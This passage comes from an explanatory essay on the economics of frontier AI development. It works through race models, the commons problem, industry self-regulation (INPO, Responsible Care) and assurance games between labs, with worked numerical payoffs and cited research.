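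| Firms sharing the budget | Share spent on speed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 55% | 27% |
| 10 | 62% | 31% |

A firm's safety work matters only if that firm wins, so the return on it falls in proportion to the firm's chance of winning. When a race grows from two evenly matched firms to ten, that chance falls from one in two to one in ten. The return on speed also falls, but by less, because the firm's rivals together have a greater chance of winning, which leaves the firm more to gain by speeding up.

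Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms in the market. Below it, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When the number of firms is below the same threshold, the extra resources also make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work while also moving faster, but above the threshold they make it more dangerous.

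UChicago Harris, the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, published an account of the paper (2026) in which Dziuda explains why a firm would join a race with a negative expected value. A catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a lab's calls for regulation could therefore be sincere without being selfless, because a common rule would relieve it of the pressure to keep up. In the terms used earlier, these firms are in a prisoner's dilemma rather than deadlock.

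### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes the same thought further and concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy. Two players each have an AGI that they could deploy. The first to do so is the leader and the other is the follower. Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, *π* the chance that it is safe, *S* the follower's share of the value, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each player, and *I* the cost of deploying. The payoffs are:

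Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is above *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), which doesn't contain *D*.

Suppose that an AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, that a safe one is worth 8 to the leader and nothing to the follower, and that deploying it costs the leader 4. If each player would lose 20 in a catastrophe, the leader expects to lose 1.6 and the follower 4. If each would lose 100, the leader expects to lose 17.6 and the follower 20. Leading is better by 2.4 in both cases, so both players want to go first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed.

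Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". A player prefers leading to following once the AGI is worth more than 5, but breaks even only if it is worth 10 when a catastrophe does 20 in damage, or 30 when it does 100. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the region, from 5–10 to 5–30. (Tan's proof subtracts the two thresholds in the wrong order, but the conclusion is right.) Giving the follower a quarter of the value would raise the lower limit from 5 to 10. A cost that falls only on whoever deploys the AGI, such as legal liability, would not cancel out when a player compares leading with following.

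The earlier example with two labs had the same property, since the gain from matching a fast rival was 4 in all three games.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other still deploys at the same moment with the same chance of safety. But in his model, safety improves with research time. Suppose that when one player waits, the other feels less hurried, takes longer and reaches a 90% chance of safety instead of 80%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, a player who waits expects to lose 10, while a player who leads expects to lose 17.6. The loss from a catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison, and waiting is the better choice whenever that loss exceeds 24.

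Tan defends the assumption by distinguishing two stages of a race. Abraham and colleagues, who found that a large enough shared risk makes mutual restraint stable, model players who have not started racing. Tan models a race already under way, in which each player takes the other's acceleration for granted. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this starting point, arguing that a country's own conduct affects how likely its adversary is to race. Similarly, in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down as well. Tan's assumption is more plausible for the last days before a launch than for the years of development before it, when rivals still have time to react.

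If each player thinks it is the more careful one, the cost of a catastrophe affects the decision again, and a higher cost makes each player more willing to deploy first. Leading then brings an extra benefit, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", equal to the cost of a catastrophe, *D*, times the difference in safety. If a player puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 70%, and a catastrophe would cost 20, the premium is 2. The AGI then has to be worth only 2.5 for the player to deploy first, instead of 5. If a catastrophe would cost 100, the premium is 10, and the player would deploy first even if the AGI were worth nothing. Tan reads public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as reasoning of this kind. Each of them can act on the belief that it is the most careful, even though at most one of them can be right.

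### Launching early, or letting a rival go first

All the models above predict haste. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) derives both haste and delay from one model. Two firms have each finished a system that may be unsafe. A firm can launch now, find out whether its system is safe, and withdraw it if not. Or it can test for one period and then launch if the tests find no problem. A safe system earns 1 per period, which the firms split if both are on the market. An unsafe one costs the firm a liability payment. A firm that launches a safe system early keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives later.

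Suppose each system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, independently of the other. Suppose also that liability is 10, the two periods count equally and the tests catch every flaw. A launch now would lose 0.1 on average in its first period (0.9 − 1) and reveal nothing that the tests would not, so the firms would earn the most in total if both waited. The table shows what one firm earns, depending on the share that an early launcher later keeps.

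| Early launcher's later share | Launch while rival waits | Both wait | Both launch | Wait while rival launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.517 | 0.495 | 0.445 | 0.374 |
| 60% | 0.476 | 0.495 | 0.445 | 0.414 |
| 55% | 0.436 | 0.495 | 0.445 | 0.455 |

When the advantage of going first is 65%, each firm does better by launching whatever its rival does, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 60%, a firm launches only if it expects its rival to launch, which makes it an assurance game. Choi and colleagues call a bad outcome in this game a race to the bottom driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. At 55%, both firms wait, whatever they expect the other to do. A ten-point difference in the advantage of going first therefore separates these three games, even though the technology is equally dangerous in each. A race to the bottom is also more likely when the firms' systems are more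 similar. If one system is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm can expect to have a competitor later and gains more from getting ahead of it now.

Firms delay because they can free-ride on a rival's launch. Suppose the two firms' systems share the same flaws, so that one launch reveals whether both are safe. Suppose also that the chance of a flaw is 12.5%, tests catch only 80% of flaws, and an early launcher keeps 60% of the market. A firm that launches alone then earns 0.15, while its rival learns from the launch and earns 0.35. If both wait, each earns about 0.21. Neither wants to go first, although a launch by either would raise their combined profit from 0.425 to 0.5. The firms in Doraszelski's model held back for a similar reason, but they could copy a rival's invention for free, whereas these firms copy the knowledge that a product is safe.

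This delay is "too little" entry only when judged by the firms' joint profit. If an accident would do great harm to outsiders, waiting may be better for society, and Choi and colleagues find that it usually is unless later benefits count for much more than present ones. A launch also has to be reversible for anyone to learn much from it. A firm can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but if nobody can undo the first serious failure, the launch has no value as an experiment to the firm or its rival.

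The model also covers the harm to outsiders that Armstrong and colleagues left out. A firm with no rivals launches at the right time for society if the share of the harm it pays for equals the share of the benefit it keeps. If customers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, the firm keeps a third of the benefit and should pay for a third of the harm. Making it pay for all the harm would delay useful products too long. Keeping only part of the benefit (low appropriability) delays the launch, while paying for only part of the harm (the hazard externality) hastens it, and here the two effects can cancel exactly. But two rival firms that each pay this share may still launch too early, because each is trying to get ahead of the other.

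### Does safety have to cost speed?

All of these models make safety a handicap in some way. Armstrong and colleagues subtract it from a team's score, Polborn's restrictions weaken the product, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues take speed and safety out of the same budget, and testing uses up a period in Choi and colleagues' model. Tan uses "alignment tax" to mean the time and computing power that safety work takes away from development. As evidence that developers avoid it, he cites OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, after both of the team's leaders resigned. This episode suggests a conflict over priorities inside one lab, but we can learn little from it about how much faster a lab gets by doing less safety work.

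Even when safety work slows a firm down, the firm has a reason to invest in it, because customers don't want unreliable models. A business that lets a model write its software or handle its customers' records is harmed by the model's mistakes, so it has a reason to choose a model that makes fewer of them. A regulator can also keep an unsafe model off the market. *Who's Driving?* (2025) goes further and argues that network effects in safety investment can reverse the usual dynamics of an arms race. Network effects occur when something becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. If one lab's safety work makes similar work more valuable to the others, each lab has a reason to invest more in safety when the others do.

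A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how much difference such rewards could make. Suppose that customers' preference for safe models gives back a fraction *b* of the score that safety costs, so that a team's score is *c* − (1 − *b*)*s*. The runner-up then has to cut its safety further to overtake, and the leader can choose:

*s* = *Δ* / ((1 − *b*)*e*), up to a maximum of 1

In the example with teams A and B, A's safety level was 0.4. It rises to 0.8 if customers make up half of the ground A loses by being safe, and to 1 if they make up 60%. The leader chooses complete safety once its head start covers the ground that customers don't make up. If *b* is above 1, a team gains ground by being safer, so every team chooses complete safety and competition stops being a source of risk.

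Regulation has a different effect in this example, where it lets the leader be safer than the law requires by the amount of its lead. If nobody may release a system with a safety level below 0.5, A, the leader, can choose 0.7, because B would have to go below 0.5 to overtake it.

Whether real rewards are large enough depends on which kind of safety customers can see. Like the car buyers in Askell and colleagues' example, customers care about faults that harm them directly, such as invented facts or deleted files, and can switch to a competitor. They have almost no way to judge whether a lab has taken enough care against a rare catastrophe, and each would bear only a tiny part of the damage. So *b* may be high for everyday reliability and close to zero for precautions against disasters.

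Some methods, such as those that make a model follow its instructions more faithfully, make it more useful and perhaps less likely to do something disastrous. To that extent, competition leads labs to take precautions that no customer is paying for. But where reliability and disaster prevention need different work, rewarding one can hurt the other. A lab with a fixed budget that has to compete on reliability as well as speed has more reason to take staff and computing power away from work that helps with neither.

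Rewards for a good safety record can also make labs hurry. Choi and colleagues point out that the larger market share of a lab that launches early can represent a premium customers pay for a system already proven safe. In their model, a larger share for the early launcher makes a race to the bottom more likely, whatever the reason for it. If customers trust only systems that have been on the market for a while, a lab can earn their trust soonest by launching before it finishes testing.

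## If frontier AI is a commons, what is being overused?

In the models described so far, firms take risks mainly to get ahead of a rival. Economists developed the commons model to study fishermen, who can overuse a shared resource even when there is no prize for finishing first.

### Fish, cows and village rules

H. Scott Gordon set out the economics in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource: The Fishery* (1954) to explain why fishermen stayed poor on rich fishing grounds. Suppose (with invented numbers) that each boat lands 20 tonnes a week, minus 1 tonne for every boat on the fishing ground, including itself, and that running a boat for a week costs the equivalent of 8 tonnes of fish. Six boats land 14 tonnes each and make a total profit of 36 tonnes. A seventh boat would land 13 tonnes, a profit of 5, so it joins. But it also reduces the catch of each of the other six by a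 tonne, so the fleet's total profit falls by 1 tonne. Boats keep joining until there are twelve, each landing 8 tonnes and making no profit. Too many firms joined the search for inventions for the same reason, because a newcomer gets more than it adds to the total.

Hardin concluded from his story about the pasture that users could not restrain themselves, so the remedy had to be private ownership or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which users had restrained themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Fishermen at Alanya in Turkey drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. Barnett and King, in *Good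 Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), summarise Ostrom's argument as requiring that users be able to negotiate common rules, observe whether others keep them, and enforce them. Hardin conceded in 1998 that he should have written about the tragedy of the *unmanaged* commons.

### How much of the harm does a lab count?

Suppose there are four equal labs, and a catastrophe would cost each of them $1 trillion and the rest of the world $96 trillion. Suppose also that a lab can finish a month earlier, but doing so raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. These numbers are invented too.

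| Who decides | Expected harm counted, per month one lab saves | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The lab alone | $1 billion | 1% |
| The four labs together | $4 billion | 4% |
| Everyone affected | $100 billion | 100% |

With *N* equal labs, each considers only its own loss from a catastrophe, which is 1/*N* of the labs' combined loss. If each lab loses *L* and the public loses *P*, each lab considers only *L*/(*NL* + *P*) of the total loss.

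Now suppose there is no prize for being first, but finishing a month earlier is worth $2 billion to a lab because its revenue starts sooner. Each lab speeds up, because the $2 billion exceeds the $1 billion of expected harm it bears from its own speedup. When all four speed up, each gains $2 billion but bears $4 billion of expected harm, so the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma even though they aren't racing to be first. If the month is worth $10 billion, each lab gains a net $6 billion even when all four speed up, which makes the game a deadlock. The public's expected loss is $384 billion, minus whatever it gains from having the technology sooner.

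Gan derives the one-*N*th result for a lab choosing how fast to develop. Without a contest, a lab accepts another month of delay only if it removes *N* times as much risk as the labs would require if they decided jointly. With three labs and a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a lab deciding alone requires each month of delay to cut the cumulative hazard (roughly, the monthly chances of catastrophe added up) by 0.75 percentage points, while the three deciding jointly would require 0.25. Gan leaves out both the public's losses and customers' gains, so the best pace for the labs jointly may not be best for society.

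Having fewer labs would help less than the fraction suggests. If the four merged, the new company would count only $4 billion of the $100 billion in harm and ignore the other 96%. Even a monopolist cuts corners, because most of the people it endangers are neither its owners nor its customers. This is the main thing the commons model explains that a race doesn't. The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) saw a similar gap in AI. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI's risks but put much of the responsibility for reducing those risks on developers and governments.

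The calculation assumes that labs care only about their own losses. A lab whose leaders gave the public's losses just 5% of the weight they gave their own would count $5.8 billion instead of $1 billion. Several labs say that they exist to make AI go well for everyone. If that aim affects their decisions even slightly, one *N*th is too low, though a lab would need to give outsiders' losses nearly full weight to close the gap.

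### Survival

The first candidate for the shared resource is freedom from catastrophe. Suppose that four labs each release ten models, and each release has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster from which no one recovers. Each lab adds only about a 10% risk, but the chance that none of the forty releases causes a disaster is about 67%.

One objection is that a catastrophe is a single event, while a fishery declines gradually. The incentives are much the same, but fishermen see their catches shrink and have time to react, whereas after thirty-nine safe releases the world may look exactly as it did before the first. Near misses might give some warning if labs report them and people agree on what they mean. A fish stock can also recover once fishing stops.

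*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) models a danger that depends on a threshold. AI researchers work in groups, and each decides whether to give something up to follow a safety or ethics norm. The group is safe if enough members follow the norm. Otherwise, everyone may lose part of what they have, including those who followed it. A member's decision to follow the norm therefore makes a difference only when it brings the group up to the threshold.

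Suppose there are four labs, at least three must be careful to prevent a failure, and each lab would lose half its value on average if a failure occurred. If each of the others has an even chance of being careful, a lab's own choice decides the outcome 37.5% of the time, so it should be willing to give up as much as 19% of its value to be careful. With twenty labs, of which at least fifteen must be careful, its choice decides the outcome about 2% of the time, and it should be willing to give up at most about 1%.

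In LaCroix and Mohseni's simulations, where people tend to copy whoever is doing better, cooperation is likewise more common when groups are small, cooperating requires little sacrifice, and the perceived danger is high. They suggest aiming agreements at small, independent groups, such as individual research labs, and not bundling many demands into one proposal. The advice about groups works in the model because a group that fails hurts only itself, but a catastrophe caused by one frontier lab would hit the others however they were grouped. The finding about perceived danger applies better to frontier AI, and it is discouraging if labs judge the danger by forty quiet releases.

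### Public trust

The second candidate is the industry's reputation, and with it the public's willingness to let the industry operate. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the founding chairman of the nuclear industry's new safety body said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". An accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against every plant.

Barnett and King measured this effect in the American chemical industry by looking at other chemical firms' share prices over the five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. The sample leaves out the worst accident, the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share price. In the five years after Bhopal, it cost them about 1.1%, close to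 the 1.4% that an average accident between 1980 and 2000 cost the firm responsible.

The direction of this effect helps distinguish the two models. A rival's accident helps a firm in a race, because it takes the rival out of contention or sends its customers elsewhere, but hurts the firm in a reputation commons. Barnett and King's figures show only the net result, but after Bhopal the shared damage was clearly larger than any business the other firms expected to gain.

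Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. This is a judgement, not a measurement like Barnett and King's. An investor could run the same test on listed AI companies, but a small effect would be hard to see because many other things move their share prices.

### What two industries did about it

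After Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years. The reviews are private but harsh, and Claims Journal (2010) reports that chief executives must attend a meeting on the results. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session in which they see every plant ranked from best to worst. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of INPO, judged this self-regulation a surprising success.

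The chemical industry tried a gentler approach in 1989, when its main trade association created Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. Members graded their own progress. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members' toxic emissions with those of other firms, using data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 and adjusting for plant size and line of business. Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and improved no faster. In some tests they improved more slowly, though that difference disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The association had not expelled anyone for poor performance.

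Firms choose whether to join, which could distort such a comparison, for example if the firms that joined were the ones that found pollution hardest to cut. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticise King and Lenox on this point and correct for it with a different method, but also find no reduction in pollution. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that joining cut accidents by 69%, or about 3 a year per 100 plants. A second method gave 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

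One explanation for the split is that firms protected the resource they actually shared. An explosion makes the news and hurts every chemical company, while a few extra tonnes of routine emissions mostly hurt the neighbours. King and Lenox make the related point that a trade association can protect its members by changing how the public sees a problem without reducing the problem. Barnett and King found that after Responsible Care began, one firm's accident did negligible damage to the others, and they think better communication was part of the reason. Firms benefited whether or not they joined.

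If AI labs behave like chemical firms, a shared reputation would push them to prevent embarrassing failures that people can trace to a model. It would do much less to prevent a rare catastrophe of a kind that has never happened, especially if reassurance costs less than prevention.

It is hard to attribute INPO's success to any one feature. Claims Journal credits the involvement of chief executives rather than federal penalties. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, stress that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed INPO. INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Regulation also limited competition between utilities, so careful operators had less to fear from careless competitors. Outside checking doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory in 2005, but Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The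 effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

### Safety knowledge

The third candidate is knowledge of how to make AI safe, which can't be overused. A lab that uses a published method for detecting deception in models leaves just as much of it for the others, unlike a boat that catches a fish. Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't reduce what is left and it is hard to keep others from using it. Arrow's argument about inventions therefore applies to safety knowledge, and too few people will pay to produce it because they can use what others produce. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this free-riding among the ways that shared AI resources could fail.

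The one-*N*th calculation also applies to safety research, where a lab that pays the full cost gets only one-*N*th of the labs' combined benefit. Suppose that a safety method would cost $100 million to develop and would reduce each of four labs' expected losses by $40 million. It is worth $160 million to the labs together, but no lab will pay for it alone. With the same ratio of public to private losses as before, it would also save the public $3.8 billion. The remedy is to fund the research and spread the results, rather than to limit use as one would with an overused resource. A lab that has developed a method also has a reason to keep it secret if it makes the lab's models more reliable than a rival's, and the waste then comes from other labs not using a method that already exists.

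More safety knowledge makes each step in capability less dangerous, but labs may respond by moving faster, which undoes part of the improvement. In Gan's scenario, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept to the same pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%.

### Could the labs govern themselves?

Frontier AI is very different from Hardin's open pasture. There are only a few labs and their leaders know one another, so they can bargain. Entry costs billions of dollars, so newcomers can't keep arriving until nobody makes a profit, as they do in Gordon's fishery. These differences are reasons to doubt that a tragedy will follow and to think that an agreement might hold. But a small group of labs can still go too fast even if no one else enters, and their small number doesn't make them take the public's losses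 into account.

Ostrom found eight features common to the arrangements that lasted: clear limits on who may use the resource, rules suited to local conditions, a say for users in the rules, monitors who answer to the users, penalties that start small and rise, easy ways to settle disputes, a government that lets users organise, and, for larger systems, several layers of organisation. The three industries differ most clearly on four of these.

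| | Nuclear operators (INPO) | Chemical firms (Responsible Care, 1990s) | Frontier labs (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | Every US utility with a nuclear plant | About a tenth of firms, with a third of plants | Most major labs, by choice |
| Monitoring | Regular inspection by peers | Self-assessment | Safety audits, but no limit on speed to check |
| Penalties | Peer pressure, then the regulator | Expulsion, never used | None in the labs' main agreement |
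| Government's role | Strong regulator in the background | Antitrust rules limit what an association can punish | No regulator behind the labs' own forum |

Lawfare reports that every major lab except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own association, and that the forum has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. xAI did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, along with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Gan notes that the accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and doesn't address speed.

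Some lab leaders want something stronger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind favours a standards body that the industry funds and the government supervises, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that could block a release. Hassabis's proposal is closer to Ostrom's self-government, and Amodei's is closer to Hardin's coercion. New entrants could strain either. They are already a problem for INPO, which several nuclear startups are reluctant to join, according to Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026).

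Even a forum with inspectors and penalties would leave the larger problem of harm to outsiders. Ostrom limited her study to renewable resources, and to situations in which users could badly harm one another but not outsiders. Frontier AI falls outside both limits. In the example above, four labs that met all eight of her conditions might agree to count $4 billion of the expected harm from each month a lab saves, but they would have no reason of their own to count the other $96 billion.

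## When would labs slow down if they trusted each other to do the same?

In an assurance game, labs can keep an agreement without penalties, because no lab wants to break it while the others keep it. Whether frontier labs are in such a game depends mainly on how much each would lose in a catastrophe compared with what it could gain by going ahead alone.

### How dangerous does racing have to be?

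Suppose two labs each choose once whether to build a very powerful system or hold back. If neither builds, both get 0. If one builds, its system causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, and each lab then loses *D*. Otherwise the builder gains *W*, and its rival loses *L* by being left behind. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system affects the payoffs.

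A lab whose rival holds back gets 0 by doing the same. By building, it gets (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* on average. Holding back is therefore the better reply when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

The threshold is 50% if a lab would lose as much in a catastrophe as it could win, 10% if it would lose nine times as much, and 1% if it would lose 99 times as much.

The loss from coming second, *L*, doesn't appear in this condition, because a lab can't come second to a rival that isn't building. Fear of being left behind therefore can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does increase the trust a lab needs before it will hold back.

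Let *q* be the lab's estimate of the chance that its rival holds back. If the rival does hold back, building is a mistake that costs the lab *pD* − (1 − *p*)*W*. If the rival builds, holding back is a mistake that costs (1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*)/2, because the lab gives up an even chance of gaining *W* instead of losing *L*. After weighting each mistake by its probability, the lab should hold back if:

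*q*[*pD* − (1 − *p*)*W*] > (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*)/2

The table gives the confidence in its rival that a lab needs when a catastrophe would cost it nine times what it could win.

| Chance of catastrophe | Second place costs nothing (*L* = 0) | Second place costs as much as winning gains (*L* = *W*) | Second place is as bad as a catastrophe (*L* = 9*W*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
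| 15% | 46% | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | 29% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 15% | 26% | 64% |
| 50% | 6% | 11% | 38% |

When the risk is just above the 10% threshold, a lab has to be nearly certain that its rival will hold back before it does the same, because building alone is only slightly worse than both labs holding back. At a 20% risk, a lab that finds second place acceptable needs much less assurance than one that badly wants to avoid it.

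As Tan found, *D* cancels out of a lab's loss from holding back while its rival builds, so both labs building remains an equilibrium however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan's result applies when *q* = 0 and the *W*/(*W* + *D*) threshold applies when *q* = 1, so they can both be true of the same two labs.

Below the threshold, the labs may be in a prisoner's dilemma or in deadlock. If a lab loses nothing by coming second and *D* is nine times *W*, each lab expects (1 − *p*)*W*/2 − 9*pW* when both build. That is positive when *p* is below about 5%, so the labs prefer a race to joint restraint and are in deadlock. They are in a prisoner's dilemma only when *p* is between about 5% and 10%.

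The thresholds depend heavily on the payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compares always developing safely with always developing unsafely. Two safe players earn 59 each, while an unsafe player that meets a safe one earns 121.6 if it avoids disaster. Because the gain from racing alone is so large, mutual safety becomes an equilibrium only when the risk of disaster reaches about 51.5%. Mutual racing stops being an equilibrium above 92.1%, because a disaster in this game takes away only the unsafe player's earnings, so a player can escape the risk by developing safely. A player could not escape a shared catastrophe this way.

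### Two firms that can respond to each other

Labs can repeatedly adjust how fast they develop AI in response to one another. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing).

In the new model, a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than a racing firm advances. The threshold represents the state of safety research, or how well institutions have prepared. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Once its capability is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

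Each unit of a firm's capability raises its profit by *α*, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by a smaller amount, *β*, so both firms become more profitable if they advance together. They can pace, which means advancing with the threshold at speed *g* and running no risk. If they race instead, their profits grow faster, but a disaster is certain to happen eventually.

Fudenberg and Koh express the danger of racing as an "effective hazard". This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual risk, which may rise over time. They compare it with two cutoffs:

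Lower cutoff: (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

Upper cutoff: (1 − *g*)*α*

The factor 1 − *g* is the extra speed a firm gains by racing instead of pacing. The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race. The upper cutoff is the extra growth a firm gets from racing if its rival's speed stays the same.

Their main theorem covers equilibria in which firms respond only to current capabilities and the current safety threshold, and it divides the possibilities into three regions.

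- **Effective hazard below the lower cutoff:** racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has two firms that are level at the threshold pacing forever.
- **Between the cutoffs, or equal to either:** racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Above the upper cutoff:** pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not.

In the worked case, *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *g* is ½ and the discount rate is 3 per arbitrary unit of time, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. For each unit of starting profit, each firm gets 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 if both pace and 1/(2 + the effective hazard) if both race.

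| Effective hazard | Each firm's payoff if both race | Each firm's payoff if both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leading firm slows down or races depending on what it expects its rival to do. The leader starts at the safety threshold with its rival slightly behind, and the effective hazard is 0.9 in both cases. If both firms follow the pacing strategy, the leader slows to the speed of safety, the follower catches up, and both then pace for good. If the follower is going to race whatever happens, the leader does better by racing immediately, which earns it 0.345, than by slowing down until the follower draws level and then racing, which earns it 0.340.

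Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so it doesn't need to trust the rival to slow down too. Staying at the threshold keeps the whole industry out of danger until the follower overtakes the leader, and that safe period is worth more to the leader than the lead it gives up.

No row of the table is a prisoner's dilemma. Two evenly matched firms can sustain pacing whenever they both prefer it to racing. If one broke away, its rival would see the breach and start racing too, so the lead wouldn't last long. Repeated dealings can in this way turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game, as Askell and colleagues also note.

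### What moves the cutoffs

Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less speed by waiting for it. If *g* rises from ½ to ¾ in the worked case, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5. Pacing then becomes a possible outcome for two firms facing a constant hazard of 0.4. In Gan's scenario, labs responded to more productive safety research by speeding up, which undid part of the benefit. Faster safety progress can instead make restraint possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But if the risk rises steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms do, because the gap opens so slowly that a race stays fairly safe for a long time.

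Stronger rivalry can also make a joint race less attractive, because the two firms gain less by advancing together when each one's progress takes more from the other. Raising *β* from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves the second unchanged. Patient firms are also more likely to pace if the risk grows during a race, since they care more about the dangerous later years.

Firms following the pacing strategy may still race if they are already too far ahead of safety. In this model, the danger continues during a pause until safety catches up. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 anywhere above the threshold, with the other numbers as before. Level firms will then pause only if their capability is within about 0.06 of the threshold. A racing pair covers that distance in about 0.12 units of time, during which their profits grow by 13%. Beyond that point, they would lose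 more by waiting for safety than they would gain, so they keep racing. Two firms that would have kept an agreement early in the race may therefore not want one later.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe a related trap in *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model of the same problem. If going past some level of capability leaves a permanent background risk that a pause can't remove, a uniformly higher risk makes the race last longer, because firms that are likely to lose everything anyway have little future left to protect.

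### When trust would make no difference

In the first row of the table, each firm gets 0.435 by racing and 0.400 by pacing. Both would reject an agreement to pace even if inspectors could guarantee that the other side would keep it. This is deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so they would also oppose a rule requiring both to pace.

A technology can have a low effective hazard and still be dangerous. At a constant hazard of 0.3, two firms that race forever will have a disaster after 3.3 units of time on average. They accept this because they discount distant profits heavily and a disaster costs them only their profits. Outsiders bear the rest of the harm. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that took some of society's losses into account would find it easier to pace.

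Suppose that a disaster also made each firm pay a fixed sum *K*, in the same units as the payoffs in the table. At a hazard of 0.3 and a discount rate of 3, the expected present cost of that payment is *K* × 0.3/3.3, or about 0.09*K*. By this rough calculation, racing loses its advantage of 0.035 when *K* reaches about 0.38, which is nearly everything the firm would be worth if it paced. A firm that had just lost all its future profits might not be able to pay that much. So whether there is an assurance problem at all can depend on the hazard externality from the commons model.

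Threats may not help either. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms discount the future heavily enough, firms that are level at the threshold in the low-risk region race forever in every equilibrium, including those in which they could reward or punish each other for past conduct. The discount rate in the worked case is too low for this stronger result to apply.

*Racing to Ruin* quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic saying in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. If they meant it, their labs are not in deadlock, though they could still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

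### How quickly would a rival notice?

So far, each firm could always see the other's capability. Real labs train and use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between developing a model and deploying it (*L* earlier stood for the cost of second place). The model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when it is deployed.

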